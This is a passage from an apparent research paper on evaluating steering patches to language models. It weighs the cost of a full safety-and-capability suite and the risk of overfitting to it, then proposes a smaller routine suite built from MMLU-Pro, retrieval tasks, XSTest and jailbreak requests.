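The most practical objection is that the suite would take too long to run. Siu and colleagues estimate that one full evaluation of a steering method takes one to three hours on a single high-end processor. Their main models have at most 8 billion weights and give answers of at most 64 tokens. The proposed suite would take much longer because it includes long documents and long answers, and because the developer has to repeat it for several strengths and controls. A company that patches a thousand customers' models could not run all of it on each one, particularly when applying the patch takes less than a second.

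A large suite also gives developers more questions to tune their patches to. Suppose a developer makes 20 equally harmless patches, tests each on the same 1,000 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. If 10% of answers change, the standard error is one point, and luck alone will raise the winner's score by about 1.9 points. After months of such choices, the suite would mostly measure how well the patches fit its questions. Publishing the suite could make this worse, because developers would start to train on similar material.

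Almost any change to a model makes something worse, so a developer who rejects every patch with a confirmed loss of ability might keep a model in service that answers dangerous requests.

These reasons justify running the large suite rarely, but not skipping it. The most expensive parts are needed only when the base model, the patch or its strength changes. If a patch goes into many customers' models, the developer could fully test a varied sample of them, including some whose safety is badly damaged and some whose safety is intact. A patch may be chosen because it happened to score well on earlier questions, and using new questions for the final test removes that advantage. This works only if someone other than the patch's developer holds the new questions and replaces them after a few uses. Limits agreed in advance let a patch pass despite some losses. Testing can't settle how much arithmetic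 ability to give up for fewer harmful answers, because that is a judgment about the model's purpose.

A smaller version would be enough for routine checks. It could consist of:

- the loss on a fixed collection of correct solutions, well-followed instructions and ordinary text in several languages, which requires no new text from the model;
- 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, for accuracy and calibration;
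- 100 retrieval tasks at the longest input that customers commonly use;
- the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, and 200 harmful requests, half of them with jailbreaks;
- 50 open questions with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

These numbers are large enough to catch serious failures. A fall in retrieval from 98% to 73%, like the one Luo and colleagues found under query steering, would be obvious in 100 tasks. If a patch made the model ramble without stopping on one question in ten, 50 questions would produce at least one such answer 99.5% of the time. The small version would miss a two-point loss in reasoning or a problem confined to Bengali, so a new patch should still go through the full suite before use, even if the small version finds nothing. A clear failure in any ability should trigger the full tests for that ability.
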